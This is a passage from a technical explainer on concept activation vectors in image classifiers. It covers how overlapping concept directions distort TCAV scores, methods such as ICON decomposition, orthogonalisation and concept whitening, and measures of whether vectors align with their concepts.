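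The networks had six convolutional layers, followed by averaging over positions and a single fully connected layer. Each of the three versions of the dataset had its own network. In the first version, "red" and "triangle" have no association. In the second, only triangles can be red, and in the third, the two always occur together.

The cosine between the "red" and "triangle" vectors increased with the association between the two concepts. It was not positive in the first version of the dataset and was small but positive in the second. In the third, it was almost as high as the cosine between two "red" vectors from different training runs. The increase may come from the probe images as well as from the network. Positive images for "red" contain four red objects with shapes that occur in that version of the dataset, so in the second version they contain only red triangles.

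The negative cosines between colours can also distort TCAV scores. If the three colours have orthogonal directions, the pattern-CAV for "red" contains the blue direction with a weight of −0.5. Suppose blue lowers a class score, while red and green don't affect it. The derivative along the "red" vector is then 0.5, and red gets a TCAV score of 1 only because its vector also points away from blue.

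The team then computed TCAV scores for "striped triangles", a class that has nothing to do with colour. In the first version of Elements, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers, as they should. In the second, "red" also had a high score. Nicolson and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between the "red" and "triangle" vectors. They consider it unlikely that the network used red to recognise the class, because it correctly classified all 2,374 images of striped triangles in the 5,000-image test set.

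The network made no errors on 2,374 images, so it very probably misses fewer than about 0.13% of striped triangles. Many of these triangles are green or blue, so it doesn't need red to find them. But it could still use red as additional evidence. Every red object in this version is a triangle, so treating "red and striped" as a sign of a striped triangle would never cause a mistake. Comparing the two versions doesn't show whether the network uses red, because the second network was trained on different images and could have learned to rely on red.

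Two further tests would help show whether the network uses red. One is to recolour red striped triangles blue and see whether the class score falls. The other is to compute the "red" vector from triangles only, with red triangles as positives and green and blue ones as negatives, so that shape can't contribute. If the TCAV score for "red" stayed high with that vector, the network would probably be using red. The overlap remains a very plausible explanation for the original high score, since the positive images for "red" all showed triangles.

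### Analysing concepts together

*ICON decomposition*, published in August 2026, argues that the underlying mistake is to test concepts one at a time. Its ICON method estimates how much of the variance in a layer's activations each concept explains when all the labelled concepts and the outcome that the network predicts are considered together. It includes the outcome because a concept can appear important merely by being correlated with it.

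The first step is partial least squares, which finds the direction in the activations and the weighted mixture of labels that vary together most strongly. It then subtracts what this pair accounts for and repeats the search, stopping when a new pair explains less than 1% of the total squared covariance between activations and labels.

The second step divides the variance explained by each pair among the concepts. ICON adds the concepts to a regression in order of their weight in the mixture, largest first, and credits each with only the variance that the earlier ones haven't explained. Any variance that two concepts share therefore goes to the one with the larger weight. The shares of all the concepts, the outcome and an unexplained remainder add up to 100%.

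In the two-concept model with a noise variance of 1, neckties cause half the variance in the necktie classifier's output and noise causes the other half. The beard label alone would explain 12.5% of the variance because beards and neckties are correlated. ICON gives the necktie label the larger weight and credits it with 50% of the variance. The beard label explains no further variance, so ICON correctly credits it with zero.

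The rule for shared variance is less convincing when both concepts affect the output. Suppose the output is t₂ + 0.8t₁, so that beards have nearly as much influence as neckties. ICON would give neckties 80% of the explained variance and beards 20%. The weights behind the ranking are close (1.4 to 1.3), so a small sampling error could reverse the ranking and give beards 69% and neckties 31%. The team acknowledges that the data cannot determine which concept should get the shared variance, and chose the rule because it reduces false alarms.

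Their first experiment used ToyBrains, a generator of simple images in which the experimenter sets every cause. Of 100 concepts, 85 had no influence on the images, although many were correlated with one that did. They trained 90 convolutional networks and gave each method 500 images and 30 of the concepts. They measured error from 0 to 1, where 0 means exactly the right shares and 1 means complete disagreement. ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22 in the two hidden layers they examined, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. At the final output, ordinary multiple regression did slightly better than ICON, with an error of 0.14 against 0.15.

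The correct answers in this experiment are shares of variance, which ICON also estimates. TCAV scores are not shares of variance, so part of their error comes from a difference in scale, as the team notes.

The second experiment is closer to the problem of beards and neckties. The team added an artificial microscope-lens effect to between 0 and 90% of the melanoma images in a skin dataset and trained a VGG16 on each version. As the networks came to rely more on the artefact, its share at the output rose from about 0 to 43% according to ICON. (For this comparison, they rescaled each method's scores to add up to 100% over nine artefacts and nine diagnoses.)

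They then tested the network that had never seen the microscope effect on images in which the effect's correlation with melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the effect less than 1% in the last two layers throughout. A linear classifier trained to detect the effect gave it as much as 12%, and the TCAV scores for both filter-CAVs and pattern-CAVs stayed high but fluctuated. In another test, they added a timestamp, which no network had seen in training, to some of the images with the microscope effect and to none without it. ICON again gave the timestamp less than 1%, while the pattern-CAV gave it about 9% and the filter-CAV between 0.5% and 11%.

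The 9% CAV figure is less dramatic than it may seem, because an equal division among 18 variables would give each 5.6%. TCAV is also poorly suited to the last layers, because a vector's score can only be 0 or 1 where no non-linearity follows. The team measured importance by a score's distance from 0.5, so both values count as maximally important. This may explain some of the false alarms, but not those from the linear classifier, whose score rose with the correlation.

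A third experiment applied ICON to two convolutional networks for brain scans but did not compare it with CAVs. One network predicted binge drinking with 60.0% accuracy, and ICON identified sex as the main influence on the network's output. When the team retrained it on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to chance. The other network predicted age. ICON attributed 77% of the variance in its output to age and under 1% to a few other concepts, leaving about 22% unexplained. Linear classifiers and regressions ranked employment status highest after age, but a test that held age and seven other concepts constant found no significant dependence on employment status.

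ICON can only divide the variance among labelled concepts. If the necktie labels were missing from the model and nothing else stood in for them, ICON would attribute to beards the 12.5% that the correlation produces, and the unexplained part would rise to 87.5%. A large unexplained part can come from missing labels or from the network encoding a concept non-linearly, and ICON does not show which. The team therefore recommends checking its findings with targeted tests. ICON's directions also belong to mixtures of labels rather than single concepts, so they cannot readily replace an overlapping CAV in steering.

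## Making concept directions orthogonal

An obvious response to overlapping vectors is to turn them until they are at right angles. In the two-concept model, the network's own directions for beards and neckties are (1, 0) and (0, 1), while the pattern-CAVs for a label correlation of 0.5 are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). Each vector is about 27 degrees off. Making them orthogonal only helps if it also brings them closer to the network's directions. (The calculations with this model are again illustrations, not published results.)

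### Orthogonalising by algebra

Gram–Schmidt, the textbook procedure, takes the vectors in order. It keeps the first one and subtracts from each later vector whatever lies along the earlier ones. With the beard vector first, the necktie vector becomes

$$(0.5, 1) - \frac{1}{1.25}(1, 0.5) = (-0.3, 0.6).$$

The two vectors are now orthogonal, but neither is more accurate than before. The beard vector hasn't moved, and the necktie vector, which leaned 27 degrees towards beards, now leans 27 degrees away from them.

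Symmetric orthogonalisation, also known as Löwdin orthogonalisation, treats both vectors alike. Their sum is (1.5, 1.5) and their difference is (0.5, −0.5). These two are already orthogonal, as they are for any vectors of equal length, but the sum is three times as long. Shrinking it to (0.5, 0.5) and then recombining the halves gives (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), which are exactly the network's directions. For any number of vectors, stacked as the rows of a matrix V, the formula is

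$$Q = (VV^\top)^{-1/2}\,V .$$

The rows of Q are the orthogonal unit vectors with the smallest total squared distance from the rows of V.

The recovery is exact because both vectors were off by the same angle. If beards change the activations three times as much as neckties do, the beard vector is 9 degrees off and the necktie vector is 56 degrees off. Scaling both to length 1 and orthogonalising them symmetrically leaves each 23 degrees off. Gram–Schmidt leaves each 9 degrees off if it starts with the beard vector and 56 degrees off if it starts with the necktie vector, so it helps to know which vector is more accurate. Both vectors end up with the same error in every case because two orthogonal vectors in a plane can differ from the true pair only by a common rotation.

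Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used the same subtraction with a vector trained on a classifier's false positives. They trained a classifier for a concept such as "car", collected images without cars that it mistook for cars, and trained a second vector on those images. That vector could only represent things that tend to accompany cars. Its cosine similarity with the original vector averaged 0.62 across their concepts. After they subtracted the "car" vector's component along the second vector, synthetic images optimised to match the result contained much less vegetation and road. They suspect that subtracting several unwanted vectors in turn could help further, but they note that this assumes orthogonalising works better than retraining with more of the difficult negatives.

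All of this presupposes that the true directions are orthogonal. Suppose instead that they are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.6, and that the labels are uncorrelated, so that both pattern-CAVs are correct. The angle between them is 53 degrees. Symmetric orthogonalisation turns each vector 18 degrees outwards, to (0.95, −0.32) and (0.32, 0.95). The new beard vector is the same as

$$1.19 \times (1, 0) - 0.40 \times (0.6, 0.8),$$

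so steering with it removes a third as much necktie as it adds beard. The original vector added only beard.

A label correlation of 1/3 in a network with orthogonal directions also produces a cosine of 0.6. In that case, turning each vector by the same 18 degrees corrects both. The vectors alone don't show whether the cosine comes from the labels or the network, so balanced labels or paired images should come before any orthogonalisation.

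Making concept vectors orthogonal can do more damage when the concepts truly overlap more. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* found average cosines of about 0.1 between different concepts in pretrained image encoders. Making such a pair orthogonal would turn each vector by only 3 degrees. But Scherbakov and colleagues found a cosine of 0.943 between warmth and empathy in a language model. If that reflects what the two concepts have in common, making the pair orthogonal would turn each vector 35 degrees away from the direction that represents its concept.

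### Training the vectors together

Erogullari and colleagues presented their method at the 2025 World Conference on eXplainable Artificial Intelligence. They fit the vectors with a two-term loss that penalises overlap, rather than applying an exact formula to finished vectors, so the result can be a compromise.

The first is the CAV loss, which for pattern-CAVs is the squared error from predicting the activations from the labels. If it is averaged over images and every label has a variance of 1, it equals a constant plus

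$$\sum_i \|w_i - v_i\|^2 ,$$

where vᵢ is concept i's ordinary pattern-CAV and wᵢ the vector being trained. This term therefore pulls each vector back towards its pattern-CAV, equally strongly from every side.

The second is the orthogonality loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = \|CC^\top - I\|_F^2 .$$

C has one row per concept, scaled to length 1, so CCᵀ is the cosine matrix. Subtracting the identity matrix I removes the ones on its diagonal, and the norm adds up the squares of the remaining entries, counting each pair of concepts twice. In the earlier example with cosines of 0.6, −0.5 and −0.4 between beard, necktie and lipstick, the loss is 2 × (0.36 + 0.25 + 0.16) = 1.54. Because the cosines are squared, a cosine of 0.6 adds 36 times as much to the loss as one of 0.1, so training mainly reduces the largest overlaps.

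The total is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} .$$

Setting α = 0 gives the ordinary pattern-CAVs. The table shows the minimum for other values of α, starting from the vectors (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), which have a cosine of 0.8, and assuming the CAV loss allows vectors of any length. The last two columns give each vector's error under two explanations of that cosine: the label correlation of 0.5 produced all of it, or the labels are uncorrelated and the network's own directions overlap that much.

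| α | Cosine after training | Error if the labels caused the overlap | Error if the network's directions overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 27° | 0° |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 22° | 5° |
| 1 | 0.21 | 6° | 21° |
| 10 | 0.02 | 1° | 26° |

In the first case every increase in α improves the vectors, and in the second every increase makes them worse.

Joint training also has an advantage over symmetric orthogonalisation of unit vectors when one concept is stronger. With beards three times as strong, the pattern-CAVs are (3, 0.5) and (1.5, 1). If α is very large, the minimum is the orthogonal pair with the smallest CAV loss. For a pair turned by an angle θ from the true directions, this loss is smallest where the squared projections of the two pattern-CAVs are largest, and those add up to

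$$10\cos^2\theta + 2.5\sin^2\theta .$$

The maximum is at θ = 0, so the loss is lowest at the true directions. The pattern-CAVs keep their lengths in this calculation, which gives the more accurate beard vector more influence.

Some pairs may need more separation than others. Erogullari and colleagues therefore allow a weight β for chosen pairs, in the modified loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}}^{\beta} = \|W_\beta \odot (CC^\top - I)\|_F^2 ,$$

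where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and W_β contains β for the chosen pairs and 1 everywhere else. Since the norm squares each entry, β = 100 makes a pair count 10,000 times as much. A β below 1 relaxes the requirement, which would suit "Goatee" and a beard vector, whose overlap comes from the meaning of the words. The researchers suggest choosing the pairs with the highest label correlations or cosines. Label correlations seem the better guide, since a high cosine alone could come from the network.

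Training can start from fitted pattern-CAVs or from random vectors. Fitted vectors usually need fewer steps, but an α that is too large can push them too far. With random vectors, both terms act from the beginning. Erogullari and colleagues monitor the average orthogonality Ō and the AUROC of each concept. They propose stopping when the average AUROC falls below a threshold, when the average drop in AUROC becomes too large, or when the AUROC of any single concept drops too much. The last rule is the strictest, because the average can stay high while one vector stops detecting its concept.

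### Forty attributes and a set of birds

They tested the method on CelebA and on their own version of FunnyBirds, the collection of computer-generated birds. It has 50 classes and labels for five body parts: beak, eye, foot, tail and wing. To create a known correlation, they generated birds with these probabilities:

| Beak | Tail 1 | Tail 2 | Tail 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 15% | 70% | 15% |
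| 3 | 15% | 15% | 70% |
| 4 | 15% | 15% | 70% |

The correlations between yes-or-no labels are lower than one might expect from the 70% figure. If the four beaks are equally common, the correlation is 0.53 between beak 1 and tail 1 but only 0.32 between beak 3 and tail 3, because tail 3 also appears with beak 4.

For each dataset they trained a VGG16 and a ResNet18 and computed pattern-CAVs in the last convolutional layer. They then trained these vectors for another 300 epochs (passes through the data). They set α to 0.1 for VGG16 on FunnyBirds and to 0.01 for the other three combinations of network and dataset.

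In all four, the vectors became completely or almost completely orthogonal. The cosine matrix for CelebA lost its blocks of female and male attributes and ended up close to the identity matrix. AUROC changed little. In most runs it rose at first, then gradually fell to slightly below its starting value. Erogullari and colleagues plot these changes without giving exact figures.

The results varied between concepts, which the average doesn't show. In VGG16 on CelebA, "Pale Skin" gained the most AUROC, "Young" lost the most, and "Black Hair" changed the least. Both blocks included some concepts whose AUROC rose and others whose AUROC fell. All 40 concepts became more orthogonal, including those whose AUROC barely changed. Some of the 40 vectors may have turned only slightly, since a vector's orthogonality score also rises when its neighbours move away.

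To find a good α, the team repeated the CelebA training for VGG16 with 21 values from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, this time starting from random vectors and running for 500 epochs. Orthogonality increased with α and then levelled off. Small values slightly improved AUROC compared with no penalty, and large values drastically reduced it. Between 10⁻⁴ and 1, the vectors were fully orthogonal and had a higher AUROC than without the penalty.

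That range is wide enough that α is fairly easy to choose in this setting, but the same values won't transfer directly to another network. Doubling all activations quadruples the CAV loss and doesn't change the orthogonality loss, so α would have to be four times as large to keep the same balance between the two. The starting point and the learning rate probably matter too. In the earlier runs, which also used values of α within this range, AUROC mostly ended slightly lower than it began.

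The collapse at very large α is partly a failure of the training procedure. Many orthogonal sets of directions satisfy even a very large penalty, and the CAV loss still distinguishes good sets from bad ones. But the loss then has so little influence compared with the penalty that training from random vectors may never find a good set, and the likely result is random orthogonal directions.

### Why AUROC rises and then falls

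Erogullari and colleagues explain the initial rise in AUROC by the joint training, which lets the vectors make better use of the latent space. The two-concept model suggests a more specific reason, and it also accounts for the later decline. Take a label correlation of 0.5 and a noise variance of 1, and turn the beard vector from the pattern-CAV to the true direction:

| Beard vector | AUROC in the original proportions | AUROC with balanced labels |
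|---|---|---|
| Pattern-CAV, 27° off | 0.929 | 0.875 |
| Partway, 16° off | 0.934 | 0.905 |
| True direction | 0.921 | 0.921 |

In the original proportions, AUROC rises and then falls to slightly below where it started, as in the experiments. The best classifier for these proportions is the filter-CAV, which is 16 degrees from the true beard direction, and the vector passes it on the way there. A small necktie component helps to detect beards as long as bearded people tend to wear neckties. Losing that help causes the final decline in AUROC, even though the vector gets more accurate throughout.

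If this is what happened in the experiments, a stopping rule based on AUROC would end training too early. Measuring AUROC on test images in which beards and neckties are uncorrelated would avoid the problem, because AUROC on those images rises throughout training.

Even with balanced images, however, AUROC isn't always a reliable guide. If the network's own directions have a cosine of 0.8 and the labels are uncorrelated, the pattern-CAV is correct and has an AUROC of 0.862. Turning it 27 degrees, until it is orthogonal to the necktie vector, raises AUROC to 0.875 because neckties then interfere less with the beard score. The turned vector detects beards better but describes what a beard does to the activations less accurately. AUROC alone can't show whether the gain for "Pale Skin" is of this kind, or whether the loss for "Young" is just the harmless loss of a correlated clue.

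### How much does the penalty constrain?

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues doubt that penalising cosines is practical unless researchers train many CAVs together. A high-dimensional space contains an enormous number of nearly orthogonal directions, so a few vectors can satisfy the penalty in many ways, most of them unrelated to the concepts.

Counting degrees of freedom supports the objection at first. Forty unit vectors in 512 dimensions have 40 × 511 = 20,440 degrees of freedom, and making all 780 pairs orthogonal removes 780 of them, or less than 4%. The share is far smaller with flattened activations. Random vectors would have an Ō of about 0.965 or more, so the nearly perfect orthogonality in the CelebA experiment isn't much of an achievement by itself. The results at very large α also fit the objection, since those vectors were fully orthogonal but detected their concepts poorly.

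But the objection is weaker when training starts from fitted vectors. The CAV loss pulls each vector towards its own pattern-CAV, and the orthogonality loss pushes it away from the other vectors in the set, so with plain gradient descent the 40 vectors stay in the 40-dimensional subspace that their pattern-CAVs span. Forty unit vectors in that subspace have 40 × 39 = 1,560 degrees of freedom. Orthogonality removes half of them, regardless of the number of concepts or the size of the layer. The other half correspond to rotations of the whole set, which only the CAV loss can determine.

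The objection does hold for concepts that are missing from the set. In the earlier example, beards and neckties are correlated with being male but not with each other, and their vectors have a cosine of 0.2 because both contain part of the male direction. Symmetric orthogonalisation turns each vector by only 6 degrees, mostly not towards its true direction. The beard vector is still 25 degrees from the true direction, compared with 27 before, and keeps most of its male component. If the set also includes a vector for "Male", symmetric orthogonalisation of the three unscaled vectors recovers all three directions exactly.

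CelebA is a favourable case in this respect because "Male" is among its 40 labels. But it has no label for suits, and people who wear neckties usually wear suits too. A necktie vector could contain a large suit component and still be orthogonal to the vectors for the other 39 labels.

The experiments with 40 concepts therefore show that the penalty can be satisfied with little loss of AUROC, but not that 40 concepts are enough to isolate each one. One could test this by training the beard vector together with 5, 10, 20 and 40 others and comparing it each time with the change between paired images. FunnyBirds would suit such a test well because its birds have exchangeable body parts.

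Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' measurements are another reason not to rely on cosines. They regard a high average cosine between concepts as a likely sign that the vectors are misaligned, but they don't take a low one as proof that the vectors are aligned. Even a high cosine is only a rough sign of misalignment. They trained one kind of vector to match the outlines of objects in the images, once with flattened activations and once with spatially pooled ones. The average cosine between concepts was 0.336 with flattened activations and 0.055 with pooled ones, yet accuracy on images with replaced backgrounds was almost the same, at 59% and 61%.

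### Reshaping the latent space

An earlier method changes the network instead of the vectors. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, replace one of a network's batch normalisation layers, which keep activations on a similar scale during training. Their replacement first whitens the activations, which removes the correlations between channels, and then rotates them with a matrix Q so that each concept gets an axis of its own. With ψ for the whitening step, the rotation maximises

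$$\sum_j q_j^\top \left( \text{mean of } \psi(z) \text{ over images of concept } j \right),$$

where qⱼ is the axis for concept j and all the axes must be orthogonal. Rotating whitened activations leaves them uncorrelated, so the second step doesn't undo the first.

Training alternates between the two goals. It improves classification with Q held fixed, and after every 20 batches of images it updates Q using the concept images. An already trained network needs about one more epoch. Chen and colleagues did this with four networks that classify photographs of places, taking their concepts from cropped images in another dataset. Accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points, as in ResNet18, where it fell from 54.5% to 53.9%. It rose slightly in two of the networks.

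In a ResNet18 with seven concepts, the average cosine between activations of images showing different concepts was 0.05 with concept whitening and about 0.74 without it. These cosines are between activations of individual images, so they aren't comparable with cosines between CAVs. A third network, trained to tell the concepts apart but not whitened, also averaged about 0.74, so learning to distinguish concepts evidently doesn't make their activations orthogonal.

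The main drawback is that retraining changes the network, so someone who wants to know how an existing classifier treats beards learns how the retrained version treats them instead. The method also requires access to the training process and images for every concept. These conditions may be acceptable for a network that is still under development. Researchers continue to use the method, including outside image recognition. *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (2025) applies it to crystals.

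A second cost is that whitening makes the axes uncorrelated even when the concepts are not. In the two-concept model without noise, and with the network otherwise unchanged, the score on the beard axis is

$$1.12\,t_1 - 0.30\,t_2$$

for a label correlation of 0.5. A necktie lowers the score by about a quarter as much as a beard raises it. Two accurate axes would have to be as correlated as beards and neckties are in the photographs, and whitening rules that out. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty with the example of airplanes and sky. They suggest grouping related concepts, so that axes may be correlated within a group but not between groups.

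A method can also separate concepts without making their directions orthogonal. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) gives each concept a filter that detects it and a signal vector that describes its effect on the activations. It penalises overlap between each filter and the other concepts' signal vectors, but allows the signal vectors to overlap one another. For example, if two concepts have signal vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the filter (0.8, −0.6) responds only to the first and the filter (0, 1) only to the second, even though the cosine between the signal vectors is still 0.6.

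### Orthogonal directions without labels

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest that methods without concept labels might find separate directions more reliably. *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues, 2023) describes one such method, which predates the orthogonality loss. It averages each channel over positions and applies singular value decomposition, which finds orthogonal directions, ordered by how much of the activations they account for. To rank these directions by their influence on a class, the method then multiplies each activation by the gradient of the class output along the direction and compares the result with the results for other classes.

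Finding directions without choosing the concepts in advance avoids testing only for what the researcher expects, but someone then has to work out what the directions mean. Graziani and colleagues showed 30 people image regions that matched the directions they had found in Inception V3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. When one region in a group belonged to a different direction, the participants identified it 88% of the time. This is good evidence that the directions are recognisable, though the method won't necessarily find a direction for any particular concept.

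The decomposition also makes the directions orthogonal regardless of what the network has learned. In the two-concept model with a label correlation of 0.5, it gives (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first represents having both a beard and a necktie, and the second represents having a beard but no necktie. Both are 45 degrees from the network's directions, farther than the pattern-CAVs. When the concepts are equally strong, this happens for any nonzero correlation.

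Graziani and colleagues found that the most important direction for police vans was mixed, responding to both vehicle parts and dogs. They grouped the images that activated it most strongly and used the mean activation of each group as a new vector, which produced one vector for the graphics on the vans and another for dog fur. The team deliberately gave up orthogonality between the new vectors because they considered it more important for each vector to have a single meaning.

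Other unsupervised methods learn a dictionary of directions for reconstructing the activations. This objective can favour orthogonality without explicitly requiring it. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which exactly two directions are active for an input, and proves that a small training step can't increase their overlap, except by amounts that become negligible as the step shrinks. Low cosines in a learned dictionary may therefore come from the training objective, as they do with an explicit penalty.

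## Checking that the separated directions represent their concepts

An average orthogonality Ō of 1 after training shows that the penalty made the directions orthogonal, not that they represent their concepts. Applying Gram–Schmidt to forty random vectors also gives an Ō of 1, although none of the resulting vectors represents a concept such as beards or neckties.

Whether a separated direction represents its concept has to be tested on images. AUROC on held-out images is the weakest check, because a vector for suits would also detect neckties well, since the two often appear together. Localisation shows which part of an image produces the score, so it would expose the suit vector, but perhaps not a vector for shirt collars, which are right next to neckties. Paired images that differ only in the necktie show whether adding a necktie moves the activations in the vector's direction. Steering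 is the strongest check, because it moves activations along the vector and shows how this changes the rest of the network's response to the target concept and to the others.

### Detecting a concept without having seen it

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues first created the false-positive vectors, which they later subtracted from their ordinary CAVs, as a test of classification accuracy. They ran each of their 148 ResNet50 classifiers on more images without its target object until it had wrongly accepted 50 of them. For each classifier, they then trained a second one to separate these 50 false positives from the original negatives, so none of its training images contained the object.

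The second classifiers averaged 74% accuracy on 100 new images with each object and 100 without it, compared with 81% for the ordinary classifiers. The two vectors for an object were also similar, with a mean cosine of 0.62. By comparison, the ordinary vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room, had a cosine of 0.44, and those for "countertop" and "toilet", the most similar pair the team lists, had 0.54.

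Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the accuracy of ordinary classifiers comes from spurious correlations, meaning features that help to predict a concept but aren't necessary for it. The design somewhat exaggerates this, because the second classifier's positives are images that score highly on the ordinary vector, so it will tend to find a similar direction whatever that vector represents. Even a perfect "car" vector would produce some false positives, because activations vary along its direction for many reasons, and a classifier trained on those images could partly recover the car direction. The 74% therefore doesn't measure the share of performance that spurious features can explain.

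The mistaken images for "car" tended to show roads and buildings, and those for "building" tended to show sky. Those for "dog" often showed other animals, which is less clearly an error because a dog is an animal. The experiment shows that accuracy is weak evidence of alignment, because a researcher who saw only the 74% would have no reason to suspect that the training images contained no cars.

### Three measures of alignment

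Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three kinds of measure to use alongside accuracy. The simplest, which they call hard accuracy, is accuracy on test images whose backgrounds they replaced with random images that don't contain the concept. A "horse" vector that relies on pasture should fail when the pasture is replaced.

The segmentation score measures localisation. A linear classifier's result is a sum over all entries of the activation, so one can split it into a contribution from each position (h, w) on the feature map:

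$$\phi_{h,w} = \frac{b}{HW} + \sum_{c} v_{c,h,w}\, z_{c,h,w} .$$

Here c runs over the channels, and H and W are the height and width of the map. The score is the share of the total positive contribution that falls inside the object's outline. If positions on the car contribute a total of 3 and positions elsewhere contribute a total of 1, the score is 0.75.

The last measure, augmentation robustness, concerns changes that shouldn't affect the concept, such as flipping the image, removing its colour, adding noise or replacing the background. If Δz is the resulting change in the activations and v has length 1, the measure is

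$$R = 1 - \text{mean of } \frac{|v \cdot \Delta z|}{\|\Delta z\|} .$$

The robustness score R has the same form as the orthogonality score, with image changes in place of the other CAVs. It also has the same weakness, since a random direction in a space of 25,088 dimensions would have an R of about 0.995. Robustness therefore matters only if the vector also detects its concept.

The team repeated the comparison five times with 50 positives and 50 negatives per concept. These are the averages for three of their methods, including the one that fits a vector to the outlines of objects:

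| Method | Activations | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | flattened | 83% | 55% | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| Classifier | pooled | 85% | 57% | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| Pattern-CAV | flattened | 80% | 54% | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Pattern-CAV | pooled | 82% | 54% | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| Outlines | flattened | 63% | 59% | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| Outlines | pooled | 73% | 61% | 0.23 | 0.99 |

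On new backgrounds, the classifiers and pattern-CAVs did little better than guessing. Reliance on the background probably explains most of the drop, but perhaps not all of it. An object pasted into an unrelated scene looks odd, and a new background can also shift every score up or down, which makes the constant b wrong even if images with the object still score higher. Hard AUROC would avoid the problem of shifted scores. The segmentation scores are also low, but a position in a late layer responds to a large part of the image, so a contribution from outside the object's outline can still come from the object.

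Pooling over positions, training on outlines, and using more images generally improved alignment, but no method produced fully aligned vectors. Someone has to draw the outlines, and a vector based on them tends to pick up textures such as shiny metal rather than features that distinguish a car, such as wheels. Averaging this vector with the classifier's vector was a reasonable compromise, giving 85% accuracy and 59% hard accuracy with pooled activations.

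More images didn't help pattern-CAVs, which also had the lowest hard accuracy of all the methods compared. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues attribute this to averaging. If 99 of 100 car photographs show a road, the one without a road barely changes the mean, whereas a classifier can adjust its boundary to fit that photograph. This also matters for the orthogonality loss, which uses pattern-CAVs.

### Where a vector responds

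A map of the contributions can reveal errors that nobody thought to test for. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that vectors for "building" often responded to the upper corners of the image, possibly as a sign that the photograph was taken outdoors. They were puzzled that the vectors responded to one corner rather than the whole sky. Pooling made these responses much less common.

Erogullari and colleagues trace a concept's score back to the pixels. The score is the dot product of an activation with the concept's CAV. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the score backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each layer according to their contributions. In the resulting heatmap, red areas raise the score and blue areas lower it.

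They show such heatmaps for four entangled pairs of CelebA concepts in VGG16. Before orthogonalisation, the heatmaps for "Blond Hair" and "Wearing Necktie" each highlighted the right region. But each also gave the other concept's region negative relevance, meaning that it counted against the concept, because the two labels rarely occur together. After orthogonalisation, most of this negative relevance was gone and the right regions still stood out.

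This is a qualitative result from a handful of photographs, and the team doesn't measure how often it holds. It does rule out that these vectors became orthogonal by turning in random directions, since a random vector wouldn't highlight hair for "Blond Hair". But a heatmap only shows where a vector responds, not what it responds to there. For example, the vectors for "Goatee" and "5 o'Clock Shadow" should both highlight the chin.

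### Agreement with paired images

Pairs of images with and without a concept provide a direction to compare a vector with. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, made such pairs for two artefacts. One was a green box in pictures of computer-generated birds, and the other was a reflection of a bright lamp in photographs of skin. They then measured how closely CAVs in ResNet18 networks matched the actual change in the activations when the artefact appeared. They computed each CAV twice, once from the pairs and once from ordinary images in the dataset:

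| Artefact | Source of the CAV | Pattern-CAV | Filter-CAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green box | pairs | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Green box | ordinary images | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Reflection | pairs | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Reflection | ordinary images | 0.47 | 0.33 |

The pattern-CAVs agree better with the change, as they did in Pahde and colleagues' experiments. The source of the images matters almost as much. With ordinary images, the pattern-CAV for the green box is about 56 degrees from the typical change, compared with 34 degrees for the one from pairs. In the training data, the box appeared only on birds from one of two classes, so the vector from ordinary images may well contain features of that class.

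Even the vector from pairs falls short of 1, because the same box doesn't move every image's activations in the same direction. If the box hides the bird's beak, for example, the change also includes the loss of the beak. A pattern-CAV from pairs is the mean of these changes, so 0.82 is probably close to the best that any single vector could do in that network. A realistic target for the orthogonality loss is therefore to raise the value for a vector computed from ordinary images from 0.56 towards 0.82. Erogullari and colleagues don't report this comparison for their vectors, although their experiment with an artificial timestamp would have made it easy.

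Steering also seems to be more reliable when paired activation differences point in similar directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis, found this pattern across behaviours in the language model Llama 2-7B-Chat. It also found that vectors from differently worded prompts pointed in distinct directions but steered about equally well, so successful steering does not prove that a vector has the one correct direction.

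### Adding a necktie

The directional derivatives behind TCAV scores measure the effect of a very small step along a concept vector, so they are a form of steering that takes little compute. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed TCAV scores for a "dog" vector and all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A step along the vector raised the output for dog breeds about 70% of the time, and the output for most other classes close to 50% of the time. In several late layers, however, dog breeds didn't stand out from the other classes. The team attributes this to poor alignment, because linear classifiers generally detect concepts at least as well in later layers as in earlier ones. A researcher who chose the layer by accuracy alone could easily have picked one of these late layers.

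Erogullari and colleagues took much larger steps and looked at the resulting pictures. A classifier like VGG16 can't produce pictures, so they used a diffusion autoencoder trained on CelebA. Its encoder turns a face into one code for high-level content and another for fine detail, and its decoder turns both back into a face. They computed CAVs for the high-level code, added the "Wearing Necktie" vector in steps of various sizes, and decoded the results.

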